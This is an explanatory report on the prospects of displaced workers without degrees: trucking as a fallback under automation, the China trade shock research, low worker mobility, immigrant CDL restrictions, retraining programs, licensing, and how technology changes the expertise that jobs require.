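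Under a simple rule in Salman's paper, a threatened job is worth its wage divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly risk of losing the work, and a safe job is worth its wage divided by the interest rate. For example, at an interest rate of 5 percent, a trucking job that pays $58,600 and has a 2 percent yearly risk is worth about $837,000, while a safe job that pays $45,000 is worth $900,000. A newcomer would choose the safe job, but an experienced trucker would stay if switching cost more than $63,000 in retraining and lost pay. The rule exaggerates the risk because it assumes that a displaced trucker never earns anything again, but the difference between newcomers and experienced drivers doesn't depend on that assumption. For a driver who stays, an endorsement is a sensible way to improve the odds of keeping work.

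### A refuge that may close

The dread stage has some advantages for displaced workers, because fewer young people compete for openings and the openings pay better. A factory worker laid off at 60 who met the medical requirements for a commercial license could drive until retirement and earn the higher pay for most or all of that time.

For a 45-year-old, trucking is worth much less as insurance if the work lasts only a few years. The median heavy truck driver earns about $21,300 a year more than the median warehouse order filler, at full-time hours, or about $426,000 more over twenty years. If the trucking work lasted only five years and the driver then moved to a warehouse job, the gain would be about $106,000, before the cost of getting the license. An obsolescence rent as large as the teamsters' 8.1 percent would add only about $24,000 over those five years, and it would have to be many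 times larger to make up for the fifteen lost years. Trucking jobs are unlikely to vanish all at once, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

The same result holds in the basic version of Cavounidis and colleagues' model. More young people enter when they expect higher lifetime earnings, so if fewer enter during the dread stage, their expected lifetime earnings must have fallen despite the higher wage. A 45-year-old with two decades of work ahead is closer to the model's young worker than to its old one, which may partly explain why entry into trucking fell most among men aged 30 to 45.

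Some workers have moved from one declining occupation to another. Cars displaced carriage and hack drivers before trucks displaced teamsters, and the number of carriage and hack drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000 between 1910 and 1920. Those who became teamsters were disproportionately older. They were a tiny part of the teamster workforce, which shrank by half in the next decade. Those still working then faced a second displacement, at an age when few teamsters managed to become truck drivers.

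Workers' caution could also cause an occupation to be automated sooner. Salman points out that when people avoid an occupation because they expect it to be automated, employers have to pay the remaining workers more, so they have a stronger reason to buy the machines. A displaced worker who enters for the higher pay may then have less time to earn it.

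## What did the China trade shock do to displaced workers, and why did few of them move?

Like the carriage drivers who became teamsters, low-paid factory workers who lost a job to Chinese imports tended to find another in manufacturing, where growing imports threatened them again. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Trade Adjustment*, found this by following individual Americans' earnings from 1992 to 2007. People who had worked in the industries that imports hit hardest earned less over the whole period than other manufacturing workers and were more likely to receive disability benefits. Better-paid workers could change employers with little loss of earnings, and those who left an employer were more likely to leave manufacturing too.

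The China trade shock is the rapid growth of Chinese imports, mainly from the 1990s to about 2010, and the job losses it caused. Imports grew faster after the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*). The episode is a good test of how fallback jobs hold up when many workers without degrees need them at the same time.

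Economists had expected the China trade shock to do little lasting harm. According to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), the prevailing view was that workers moved freely between industries and regions. On that view, a laid-off furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, would end up little worse off than a service worker with similar skills in Houston.

### Comparing places by what they made

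Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested that view by comparing 722 commuting zones, which are groups of US counties within which most residents both live and work. They calculated how much Chinese competition each zone faced in three steps:

1. Take the growth in US imports from China in each industry.
2. Assign each zone a share of that growth equal to its share of the industry's national employment.
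3. Add up the industries and divide by the number of workers in the zone.

In symbols, the exposure of zone i is

Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ,

where Lᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in industry j, Lⱼ is national employment in that industry, ΔMⱼ is the growth in Chinese imports, and Lᵢ is the zone's total employment. Suppose furniture imports rise by $5 billion, and a zone with 50,000 workers employs 2 percent of the country's furniture makers. Furniture then adds $100 million, or $2,000 per worker, to the zone's exposure. An equally industrial zone that makes aircraft parts might have almost none.

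Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories. To isolate the increase that came from China's growing capacity, the economists predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to other high-income countries, such as Germany and Japan. This approach would fail if demand for the same goods had boomed in all the rich countries at once. So they repeated the analysis without steel, flat glass and cement, because a housing boom might have raised demand for them everywhere, and the main estimate hardly changed. The zones hit by imports after 1990 had not consistently lost factory jobs faster than other zones in the 1970s and 1980s, so the results don't simply reflect an older decline.

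Between 2000 and 2007, exposure rose by about $1,000 more per worker in a zone at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. The table shows, in percentage points, how an extra $1,000 per worker over a decade changed the share of people aged 16 to 64 in each situation. The right-hand column covers people who never attended college, a narrower group than workers without degrees.

| Situation | Everyone | Never attended college |
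|---|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| Working outside manufacturing | −0.18 (not statistically significant) | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking | +0.55 | +0.83 |

People who never attended college lost almost as many jobs outside manufacturing as inside it. Shops, building sites and trucking companies therefore did not absorb the laid-off factory workers. Average weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent. Autor and colleagues suggest that local services lost customers when factory workers lost their wages, just as more people were applying for service jobs. Average pay in manufacturing did not fall, possibly because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first.

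About one in ten people who lost employment went onto federal disability insurance. In exposed zones, disability payments per resident rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

In 1991 China accounted for 3.1 percent of the world's manufacturing exports, and by 2015 it accounted for 17.6 percent, but the pressure on American industries stopped growing around 2010. In 2021, Autor and colleagues examined whether the exposed zones had recovered since then and found that the damage was still there in 2019. From 2000 to 2019, import competition lowered the share of adults in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and a drop in the overall employment rate accounted for 86 percent of that loss. Zones with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst.

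### The jobs came back, mostly for other people

The 2013 and 2021 studies compared places, so they couldn't show what happened to individual workers. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracked workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019 by linking state wage records to census and tax data.

The table compares a highly exposed zone (one standard deviation above average exposure) with an average zone. The job figures are per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000.

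| Difference from an average zone | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −8 | −14 |
| Other jobs | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs | −3 | +21 |
| Employment rate | 1.4 points lower | about 1 point lower |

The loss of 14 manufacturing jobs was about one in seven of those that existed in 2000. The highly exposed zones gained more jobs than they lost, but all of the net gain came after 2010. Their employment rate stayed lower because the working-age population grew even faster than the number of jobs. By 2019, the gap in the employment rate was no longer statistically significant. The size of the population growth is also uncertain. The main estimate was about 5 percent, falling to 3 percent after adjusting for earlier population trends, whereas the 2021 study had found modest population losses among immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39.

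Most of the new jobs were in hospitals, nursing homes, schools, grocery stores, supercenters and restaurants. Nearly all the net gains went to US-born Hispanic workers, with and without degrees, and to college-educated immigrants, mostly Asian. Women took about three quarters of the net new jobs. The net losses were among US-born white and Black workers without degrees. Black workers held only 9 percent of manufacturing jobs in 2000, but their net loss was nearly as large as white workers'.

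People who were under 18 in 2000, when the shock began, accounted for 24 of the 35 extra jobs outside manufacturing. Adults with no recorded job in 2000, many of them immigrants who arrived later, filled another large share. Former factory workers filled only 2, on net.

More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment in exposed zones came from young people not entering the industry. Cavounidis and colleagues found the same among teamsters, and Amazon similarly plans to shrink its future warehouse workforce by not hiring.

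### What the factory workers did instead

Autor and colleagues also tracked everyone who had a manufacturing job in 2000. By 2010, the employment rate of these workers was nearly 1 percentage point lower in a highly exposed zone than in an average one. By 2019, most of that gap had closed. The table shows where workers from a highly exposed zone were in 2019, per 1,000 people, compared with those from an average zone.

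| Situation in 2019 | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing job in the same zone | −12 |
| Any job in another zone | −16 |
| Job outside manufacturing in the same zone | +25 |
| No recorded job | about +3 |

These figures may understate the harm to the people the shock hurt most. The researchers dropped people from the count when they turned 65, so the 2019 comparison includes only those who were 45 or younger in 2000. A 58-year-old machinist whose plant closed in 2001 had left the sample by 2008, whether or not he ever worked again. The figures are also averages for all factory workers in the zone, including those who kept their jobs.

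Workers who stayed employed often earned less than they could have expected. In 2000, 40 percent of manufacturing workers without degrees were in the top third of the national earnings distribution, compared with 23 percent of workers without degrees in other industries. After the shock, workers who had started in the bottom or middle third were less likely to reach the top third, and some in the middle slipped to the bottom. Middle earners who stayed in manufacturing in the same zone were also less likely to move up. By 2019, workers who had started in the top third had nearly caught up with their counterparts elsewhere.

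Local service jobs took in few displaced factory workers until 2007. By 2019 these jobs had made up for most of the jobs that factory workers no longer held in manufacturing or in other zones, though they were usually in industries that pay less for the same kind of worker.

Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2026), in *To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream*, found that some workers outside manufacturing gained earnings relative to less exposed workers because their employers could buy cheaper inputs from China. This doesn't contradict the fall in average pay outside manufacturing that Autor and colleagues found in 2013, because the 2013 study compared places, while the 2026 study compared workers whose employers buy different things. The gains were smaller for people with low initial earnings and for those who had not been with their employer long. A former factory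 worker who had just started at a store would usually fit both descriptions.

### If the refuge is automated too

During the trade shock, imports threatened factories but did not replace cashiers, drivers or nursing aides. AI and robots could cut jobs in several of these occupations at once, so the workers they displace may have fewer other jobs to move into.

By 2019, 25 more factory workers per 1,000 had moved to local jobs outside manufacturing in a highly exposed zone than in an average one. If a third of those additional jobs had not existed and the workers had found nothing else, the number without a recorded job would have been about 12 per 1,000 higher than in an average zone, instead of 3. That gap would have been larger than the one in 2010, the worst year for which the researchers give a figure. This estimate is crude because some of the jobs were in hospitals or construction,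 which AI may affect much less than retail.

Young adults and recent immigrants who had never worked in a factory filled most of the new service jobs, so they would also lose out if those jobs were automated. If stores and restaurants hire fewer people, these newcomers will compete with displaced workers for the remaining openings, and Autor and colleagues' evidence suggests that the newcomers are usually hired first.

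Autor and colleagues suggest that much of the demand that created service jobs came from public money. In their account, factory workers stayed and retired in the same places, so Social Security and Medicare paid for more local health care, which brought in younger workers whose children needed schools. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the recovery depended on the local population aging. Because aging is slow, such a recovery would help little in the first years after a sudden wave of layoffs.

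### Why people stayed where they were

In a 1992 study, the economists Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found that when a US state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal within about five to seven years. Unemployment fell mainly because workers left, and the state's employment did not return to its old path. Later research, including a 2017 study by Mai Dao and colleagues, found that migration between states has become less responsive to local slumps.

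The China shock reduced the number of workers from highly exposed zones who took jobs elsewhere. Within two years, the difference from an average zone was 4 to 6 workers per 1,000 working-age residents, and in 2019 it was still about 3. Workers without degrees and white workers became less likely to leave, while college graduates became more likely to leave.

Migration did shrink the workforce in exposed zones, but because fewer people moved in. A decade after the shock began, arrivals from other zones were down by about 10 per 1,000 residents. For example, someone in Ohio who might have moved to a furniture town in North Carolina for work stayed in Ohio. Fewer arrivals reduce competition for local jobs, but they don't move displaced workers to a better job market.

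Autor and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why so few workers moved, but can't distinguish between them with their data. Workers may depend on family and friends nearby or lack the money to move. Benefits and falling house prices may make it cheaper to stay. Or the places where these workers would have gone may have been losing factory jobs at the same time.

Higher housing costs can outweigh the higher pay a worker would get by moving. Suppose a retail worker on the median wage of $17.03 an hour, or about $35,400 a year, could earn 10 percent more in a bigger city. The raise would be worth $3,540 before tax, but if rent were $350 a month higher, the worker would spend an extra $4,200 a year and be worse off. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag argued in 2017 that rising housing costs had made moves to rich cities unattractive to janitors, while lawyers still gained from them. Homeowners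 in a declining town also have to sell where prices have fallen and buy where they haven't.

Brian Cadena and Brian Kovak showed in 2016 that, during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, Mexican-born men with little schooling moved toward places with stronger demand for labor far more than similar US-born men did. Their moves also softened local slumps for US-born workers, whose employment fell about half as much in metropolitan areas with many Mexican-born residents. Stricter immigration enforcement would weaken this protection.

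Places also recovered slowly from the Great Recession. Danny Yagan found that for each extra percentage point that unemployment later rose in an area, people who had lived there in 2007 were about 0.3 points less likely to be working in 2015. He followed individuals wherever they went, so the result doesn't depend on who moved in or out. In 2021, Autor and colleagues compared places over a longer period and found lower employment rates in the hardest-hit areas ten years after the recession officially ended. Employment in coal regions was still low more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980.

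American workers without degrees have sometimes moved in larger numbers than they did during the China shock. Autor and colleagues cite studies that found migration in response to the rise and fall of coal production and to mass layoffs. Workers may therefore be willing to leave when there is a clear destination with better work. Such a destination was less likely to exist during the China shock because many industrial towns faced the same competition.

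### How large was the national loss?

Comparing zones shows how much worse one place did than another, not how many jobs the country lost. The comparison would miss any gain or loss that was the same everywhere, such as a uniform rise in employment from cheaper Chinese goods. Most studies also assume that imports affect only the zones that make competing goods. *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) argues that effects probably spread to neighboring zones. If an average zone lost sales because a neighboring factory town became poorer, the comparison would understate the damage.

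In 2013, Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese imports explained 44 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment, relative to population, from 1990 to 2007. They preferred a more cautious estimate of 21 percent, or about 1.5 million jobs, which counts only the imports that came from China's own growing capacity. In a published comment on the persistence study, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much the shock contributed to the overall decline of American manufacturing since 2000, but accepted that it may have left some communities worse off for a long time.

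Other critics think the local effects are small. AEI, a Washington think tank, compared a heavily exposed zone with one at the median and calculated a loss of about 900 manufacturing jobs, or one in 22. That is 4 or 5 jobs per 1,000 working-age residents, close to what Autor and colleagues' early estimates imply, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as large. A zone-wide average is a poor measure of harm to a few neighborhoods around a closed plant. The later estimate of 14 per 1,000 by 2019 also shows that the losses kept growing after imports leveled off.

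A third criticism is that service jobs replaced the factory jobs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that firms in highly educated parts of the country added more jobs in management, design and marketing than they cut in manufacturing. In the Midwest and South, plants closed with much less job growth to offset the losses. In a study that Autor and colleagues discuss, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the shift from manufacturing to other work between 1997 and 2007 took place within the same firms. But few of the factory workers moved into the new jobs. A company that closes a factory in Tennessee and opens a design office in California can employ as many people as before, even though its Tennessee machinists have lost their jobs.

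In an interview that Brookings published alongside *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Gordon Hanson, one of the economists behind the research, said that the findings did not contradict the view that free trade makes the economy larger. He argued that the question was how to keep trade from creating pockets of hardship. The paper concluded that average real incomes had fallen in a substantial number of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of what shoppers saved on Chinese goods.

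The effects also differed between countries. Autor and colleagues cite studies that found local manufacturing job losses in Norway, Spain, France, Italy, Australia and the United Kingdom. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because they sold much more to China. In Japan, areas whose industries saw large growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because local factories used the imports as parts.

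### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ten low-barrier occupations described earlier employ about 21.2 million Americans. Automating 7 percent of those jobs would remove about as many as Chinese competition eliminated in manufacturing, by the cautious 2013 estimate. The effects on particular towns could be quite different, though, because of where the jobs are.

Manufacturing was geographically concentrated. In 1990 it made up 27 percent of working hours in the most industrial third of commuting zones and 12 percent in the least industrial third, and single industries such as furniture were even more concentrated. Driving, retail and fast food jobs are spread far more evenly. Even in Mississippi, one of the states that rely on driving most, drivers' share of workers was less than a percentage point above the national figure. If AI reduces this work across the country, no single town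 will suffer as much as the worst-hit factory towns did, but displaced workers who move will find the same problem elsewhere. Autor and colleagues' third explanation for low mobility, that other places were in trouble too, would then apply nearly everywhere.

An even effect would also be harder to detect. Economists who compare zones can measure only the differences between them, so a technology that removed the same share of jobs in every zone would seem to have no effect. To measure AI's effect on fallback jobs, researchers will also need national evidence, such as how long displaced workers take to find work compared with earlier years.

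Some AI job losses could be as geographically concentrated as the factory closures were. If AI replaced the workers at a large call center that a town depends on, the town's shops would lose customers, as shops in furniture towns did. Robotaxis could have a weaker effect of this kind in any city, because drivers spend much of their pay locally, while part of each robotaxi fare goes to owners elsewhere. If fares fell, riders would have more to spend locally, offsetting some of the loss.

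AI could also displace workers faster than the China shock did. After China joined the World Trade Organization, the number of jobs in exposed zones took more than a decade to recover, and much of that recovery came from people who had been in school when the shock began. If AI automates several kinds of work within a few years, most displaced workers will still be of working age when they need new jobs, and the next generation won't have had time to train for different work.

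Driverless cars carry paying passengers in 15 of the country's nearly 400 metropolitan areas, so a driver who loses trips in Phoenix could still find work in a city without them. Whether a move is worthwhile depends on how long that work lasts. If moving costs $5,000 and raises a driver's income by $500 a month, the driver breaks even after ten months. Waymo now opens several cities at a time, so a driver could easily pick one that gets robotaxis before then.

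Drivers who move also add competition for the drivers already there, as Uber's newcomers did in cities without a cap on taxis. Robotaxi companies have so far favored large metropolitan areas, so driving jobs will probably last longest in smaller cities, where rent is cheaper but there are fewer riders for newcomers to share.

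## What work could take its place, and can short courses or licenses lead there?

A driver who can't avoid robotaxis by moving to another city will have to change occupation. For workers without degrees, the usual short route to better pay is a commercial driver's license (CDL), but companies are automating trucking too. Most other courses that last a few weeks lead to jobs that pay less than trucking, and the trades that pay as well can take years to learn.

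### What a commercial license costs

Since February 2022, the federal entry-level training rule has required most people seeking their first commercial driver's license (CDL) to complete theory and behind-the-wheel training with a provider on a federal registry before taking the driving test. The rule sets no minimum hours, and the instructor decides when a student is ready, so courses vary a good deal. Private schools often teach full time for about four weeks and charge roughly $3,000 to $10,000.

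Suppose a warehouse worker pays $5,000 for a course and gives up four weeks' wages, worth about $2,900. The median heavy truck driver earns $10.24 an hour more than the median order filler, so the worker would recover the cost in about 19 weeks of full-time driving. It would take longer in practice because new drivers earn less than the median. Still, the license can pay for itself well before driverless trucks become common.

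Many people who have just lost a job don't have $5,000 for a truck-driving course. Large trucking companies often pay for the course if the driver promises to stay, commonly for about a year. Drivers who leave early owe some or all of the money. The economists Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied a large trucking company that changed its training contracts over time. They found that the contracts reduced quitting and made training more profitable for the company, but their model implied that the contracts left drivers worse off.

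Early departures are common in trucking. According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), average turnover was 48 percent in 2024. At large companies that haul full truckloads over long distances, it ranged from 81 to 90 percent between 2016 and 2020. A company with 1,000 drivers and 90 percent turnover has to hire about 900 people a year, which makes trucking easier to enter. But by one industry estimate, only about 40 percent of drivers stay with a company for a full year. If trainees on one-year contracts left at that rate, most would owe money.

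### The immigrant drivers who are losing their licenses

The FMCSA rule, which took effect on March 16, 2026, closes trucking to most immigrants who are not permanent residents. States may now issue them a CDL only if they hold one of three temporary visas, for farm workers, other seasonal workers or investors. Refugees, people with asylum and DACA recipients, who were brought to the country as children and have work permits, no longer qualify. FMCSA expects about 194,000 of the roughly 200,000 immigrants in this group who now hold licenses to leave the freight market within five years, as their licenses come up for renewal.

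The agency defends the rule on safety grounds, because states can't check these drivers' records abroad. It blamed 17 fatal crashes in 2025 on drivers who would no longer qualify. Critics say the rule will do little for road safety, Rose (2026) reported in *Trump administration's crackdown on immigrant truckers rolls into appeals court*, published on the day of the appeals court hearing. Judges at the hearing questioned whether the government had justified its safety reasoning, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*.

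According to *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers* (Rahman, 2026), the same court had refused in May to suspend the rule while the case continued, and the rule was still in force in mid-November. On November 13, another appeals court stopped the government from withholding $73.5 million in highway money from New York over licenses the state had issued. That decision concerned the older regulations, so it didn't reopen the occupation to anyone. By May, federal enforcement had led to the loss of more than 28,000 licenses.

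If all 194,000 were working as truckers, about 39,000 a year would leave, adding roughly a sixth to trucking's projected yearly openings. The rule therefore makes trucking a better fallback for citizens and permanent residents for a few years.

FMCSA also estimated what the drivers would earn elsewhere. Median pay was $26.88 an hour in jobs that require a CDL and $21.62 in the jobs these drivers could most easily enter. The difference is about $11,000 a year in wages, or $16,000 with benefits. More than nine tenths of the workers used to calculate the $21.62 figure are freight laborers and delivery drivers, so the estimate assumes that most former truckers would move into other low-barrier jobs.

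The agency doesn't expect long spells of unemployment, partly because truckers already change jobs often. But many of those moves are between trucking companies, and a driver without a license can't make them. If researchers track what happens to the 194,000, the results could be the best early evidence of what truckers do when they have to leave the occupation.

### Jobs that resemble trucking

Truckers have skills that other employers want, such as handling heavy machinery. Wang, Mack and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Occupations for Truck Drivers*, used a federal database of job requirements to find similar occupations. One method grouped occupations by overall similarity, including interests and working conditions, and produced a short list with jobs such as crane operator and logging equipment operator. A looser method, which matched skills and industries, added jobs such as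 sailor, car body repairer and passenger vehicle driver. Nearly all the jobs on the two lists required little further preparation. Some, such as locomotive engineer, paid more than trucking in most states, but many paid less.

The researchers then compared the number of jobs in these occupations with the number of truckers in each state, using 2020 data. On the short list, 27 states had enough jobs if automation displaced 10 percent of truckers, but only five did at 20 percent, and none did beyond 35 percent. On the longer list, 30 states had enough jobs for up to half of their truckers.

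Both results are too optimistic, because the comparison counts all jobs, including those already filled. A state with 10,000 truckers and 1,200 jobs in similar occupations would count as having enough for 1,000 displaced drivers, even though most of the people in those jobs would have to leave to make room. If a tenth of the jobs opened up each year, the 1,000 drivers would have 120 openings. The longer list also depends on work that AI is taking over. New York was one of only two states with enough alternatives for all its truckers, because it had many passenger vehicle drivers.

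In 2017, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, examined which postings truckers clicked on. The ten occupations that interested them most paid an average of $45,233, slightly more than the $43,590 truckers earned. But those occupations had limited openings, so the analysts thought truckers would more realistically earn the average for high school graduates, about $8,000 a year less than trucking paid.

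### Four paths compared

The table compares trucking with four other paths. Pay is the national median for May 2024, and openings are yearly projections through 2034, both rounded from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Training times and costs are typical ranges.

| Occupation | Training | Cost to the learner | Hourly pay | Yearly openings | Automation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck driver | 1 to 6 months | $3,000 to $10,000, or a repayment contract | $28 | 238,000 | Driverless on a few routes |
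| Nursing assistant | 1 to 3 months | Often under $2,000, and free at many nursing homes | $19 | 210,000 | Little |
| Construction equipment operator | Weeks at a school, or an apprenticeship of 3 to 4 years | Nothing to several thousand dollars | $28 | 45,000 | Some, mainly in mines and earthmoving |
| Heating and cooling technician | 6 months to 2 years | Several thousand dollars or more | $29 | 40,000 | Little |
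| Electrician | 4 to 5 years, paid | Little, but wages start low | $30 | 80,000 | Little |

Nursing assistance is the only one of the four alternatives that has both quick entry and many openings. Federal rules require just 75 hours of training, though many states require more. A trucker who made the switch would take a pay cut of about 30 percent. The work also involves heavy lifting and turning of patients, and some men are reluctant to do it.

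Operating construction equipment suits truckers best, and a CDL helps because many employers want operators who can also haul the machines. But there are only about a fifth as many openings as in trucking. FMCSA's comparison also used a lower wage of $24.30 an hour, based on 3,420 operators.

Electricians earn the most, but the long apprenticeship rules the trade out for many. An apprentice who started at half of the $30 median hourly wage and got a $3 raise each year would take five years to reach the median.

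| Year | Apprentice electrician | Order filler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $18 |
| 2 | $18 | $18 |
| 3 | $21 | $18 |
| 4 | $24 | $18 |
| 5 | $27 | $18 |

The apprentice earns less than a warehouse worker only in the first year, by about $6,200. Income support in that year would make the trade affordable to many more displaced workers. Age is harder to overcome, because a 57-year-old would finish the apprenticeship at 62. Applicants also need an employer or union program to accept them, and programs often take only a few people at a time.

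These four occupations have about 375,000 openings a year, but only about 165,000 are outside the lowest-paid one. Displaced truckers would compete for those better-paid openings with young people leaving school and people who had lost office jobs.

### How licenses help and hurt

Licensing can raise pay in an occupation by limiting who may enter, but those limits also make the occupation a worse fallback. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that 29 percent of American workers needed a government license for their jobs. Kleiner and Evan Soltas later compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They found that licensing raised wages by about 15 percent but reduced employment by more than a quarter. The higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training, so licensing didn't leave workers in those occupations better off overall.

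Some licenses also make it harder to move to another state. In a 2020 study of 22 licensed occupations, Janna Johnson and Kleiner found that people whose licensing exam was specific to one state moved between states 36 percent less than people in other occupations, but they found no such effect where the exam was national. A CDL is more like a national license, because every state follows federal standards and a driver who moves can usually transfer it without another driving test. Electricians who move may have to requalify, since states and sometimes cities set their own rules. A trucker who retrained as an electrician could therefore earn more but find it harder to leave a declining town. Arizona began recognizing most licenses from other states in 2019, and many states have since passed similar laws.

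Rules on criminal records also vary. The CDL rules are fairly lenient, although some employers and insurers turn away drivers with felony convictions. Nursing homes may not employ anyone found guilty of abusing or neglecting patients, and many states exclude people with other convictions, so some displaced drivers cannot take the quickest alternative.

Licensing rules that exclude people with felony convictions can help people without a record who would otherwise face suspicion. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found that licenses raised Black men's pay more in occupations with such rules. Employers apparently treated the license as proof of a clean record, so they had less reason to guess from an applicant's race whether he had one.

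### What retraining achieves

The main federal retraining program, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), works through local job centers. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analyzed about 23 million periods of participation, most of them between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than 5 percent included any training. The rest involved lighter help, such as career advice and job matching.

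Among participants whose records were complete enough to tell, 27 percent went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Going back is a reasonable result if the old job was good and still exists, but a poor one if AI is replacing people in that occupation.

Heavy truck driving was the most common job after training, taken by 16.1 percent of trainees. Registered nursing was next, at 5.2 percent. Before the program, the most common jobs were customer service representative, cashier and freight laborer. If the 16.1 percent held for all 1.08 million training periods, the program sent about 25,000 people a year into trucking, or roughly one in ten of the yearly openings. The government is therefore paying for many people to move from jobs exposed to AI into one that driverless trucks threaten.

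Jacobs and Canedy scored outcomes by changes in pay and in how routine the work was. About three quarters of trainees earned more after the program than before, after adjusting for inflation, but most did not move to less routine work. Jacobs and Canedy did not measure exposure to AI, so their score can't show how risky a move into trucking is.

The pay gains probably overstate what the training did. People often enroll just after their income has dropped, so some would have recovered anyway. Trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants, which left more room for improvement. The score also leaves out people who were still unemployed afterward. Jacobs and Canedy do not attribute the gains to training, and they cite a ten-year evaluation that found no improvement in outcomes from the program's training.

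They found the most promising results among participants in apprenticeships and other employer-led programs. But only 2 percent of the training in 2023–24 was in apprenticeships, and under 10 percent was paid on-the-job training. The program spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, an average of $2,500 each. That covers a nursing assistant course, but not most CDL courses, and only a small part of a year or two of technical school.

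#### Longer training with income support

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave workers who lost jobs to imports more time and money to retrain. In a 2018 study of about 300,000 workers, the economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar groups of laid-off workers who got different decisions because some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others. The comparison separates the program's effect from differences between the workers.

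Workers with access to the program gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. Hyman attributed the lasting gains to the training rather than the cash benefits. In the regions with the worst job losses, the program also made workers more likely to change industry and move to a stronger labor market, which few workers did during the China trade shock.

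But the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years, so the program helped people through a bad decade without permanently raising their earnings. A decade is most of the time a 52-year-old machinist has left before retirement, but a 30-year-old would lose the gain with more than half of a career remaining.

#### Training for one industry

Randomized trials give the most encouraging results for a narrower kind of program, sector-based training. These programs screen applicants, train them for jobs in a single industry such as health care or information technology, and work with employers who are hiring. In a 2022 review of several such trials, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported earnings gains of about 12 to 34 percent after training. The gains came mainly from moving people into better-paid occupations, not from getting more of them into work.

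A displaced trucker shouldn't expect the same gain. The programs served low-wage workers, and one of the most successful, Year Up, took only people aged 18 to 24. Staff turned away applicants who seemed unlikely to finish, so the results apply only to the people they admitted. An applicant earning $30,000 who gained 20 percent would make $36,000, still far less than the median trucker.

Some of the trials also trained people for entry-level technology jobs, such as computer support, before AI could do much of that work. A good program today would have to choose jobs that employers will still be filling in several years. Aiming for jobs that use AI is not a safe alternative. Jacobs and Canedy cite a 2025 study by Hyman and colleagues in which trainees who chose AI-intensive occupations earned less as a result.

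Some displaced workers may also decide not to enroll because they overestimate the price, as truckers did in a survey by Shoag and colleagues.

### When technology makes a job easier to enter

Technology can also create fallback jobs, as phone navigation and Uber did. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* offers a general explanation. Every job combines expert tasks, which need specialized knowledge, with tasks most people could do. The effect of automation depends on which kind it removes.

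- If software takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains. Employment grows and pay falls.
- If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify, and those who do earn more.

Their main example compares two clerical jobs that looked equally likely to disappear 40 years ago. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the harder problems. Scanners and inventory systems took over the calculations that inventory clerks had been trained to do, leaving them with counting and stocking.

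| Occupation | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

For every 100 inventory clerks before, there were now 275, each earning 87 percent as much. Their combined pay would have grown to about 2.4 times its old level, while accounting clerks' combined pay fell by about 5 percent. Inventory work became a much better fallback for other workers, although it was worse for those already doing it.

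Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialized the words in its description are. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent. The measure is indirect, since some difficult work, such as calming an angry customer, can be described in plain words. An occupation that loses many tasks usually loses both jobs and pay, whether or not those tasks require expertise.

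The theory suggests AI could open some occupations to displaced workers. If an app could find the fault in an air conditioner from a photograph and a few readings, a heating and cooling technician might need a month of training instead of a year. The trade would then be a good fallback but would no longer pay $29 an hour. Licensing rules could prevent the shorter training by still requiring the full year. Autor and Thompson expect medical professions to resist in that way if AI lets nurses make diagnoses that only doctors make now.

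Warehouse work may be going in the opposite direction. Inventory systems first made the work simple enough for almost anyone to do, and Amazon hired huge numbers of people. Now that robots are taking over the simple physical tasks, Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become more technical and better paid, but scarcer. Workers who keep those jobs may welcome the change, but a laid-off cashier would find it harder to get hired.

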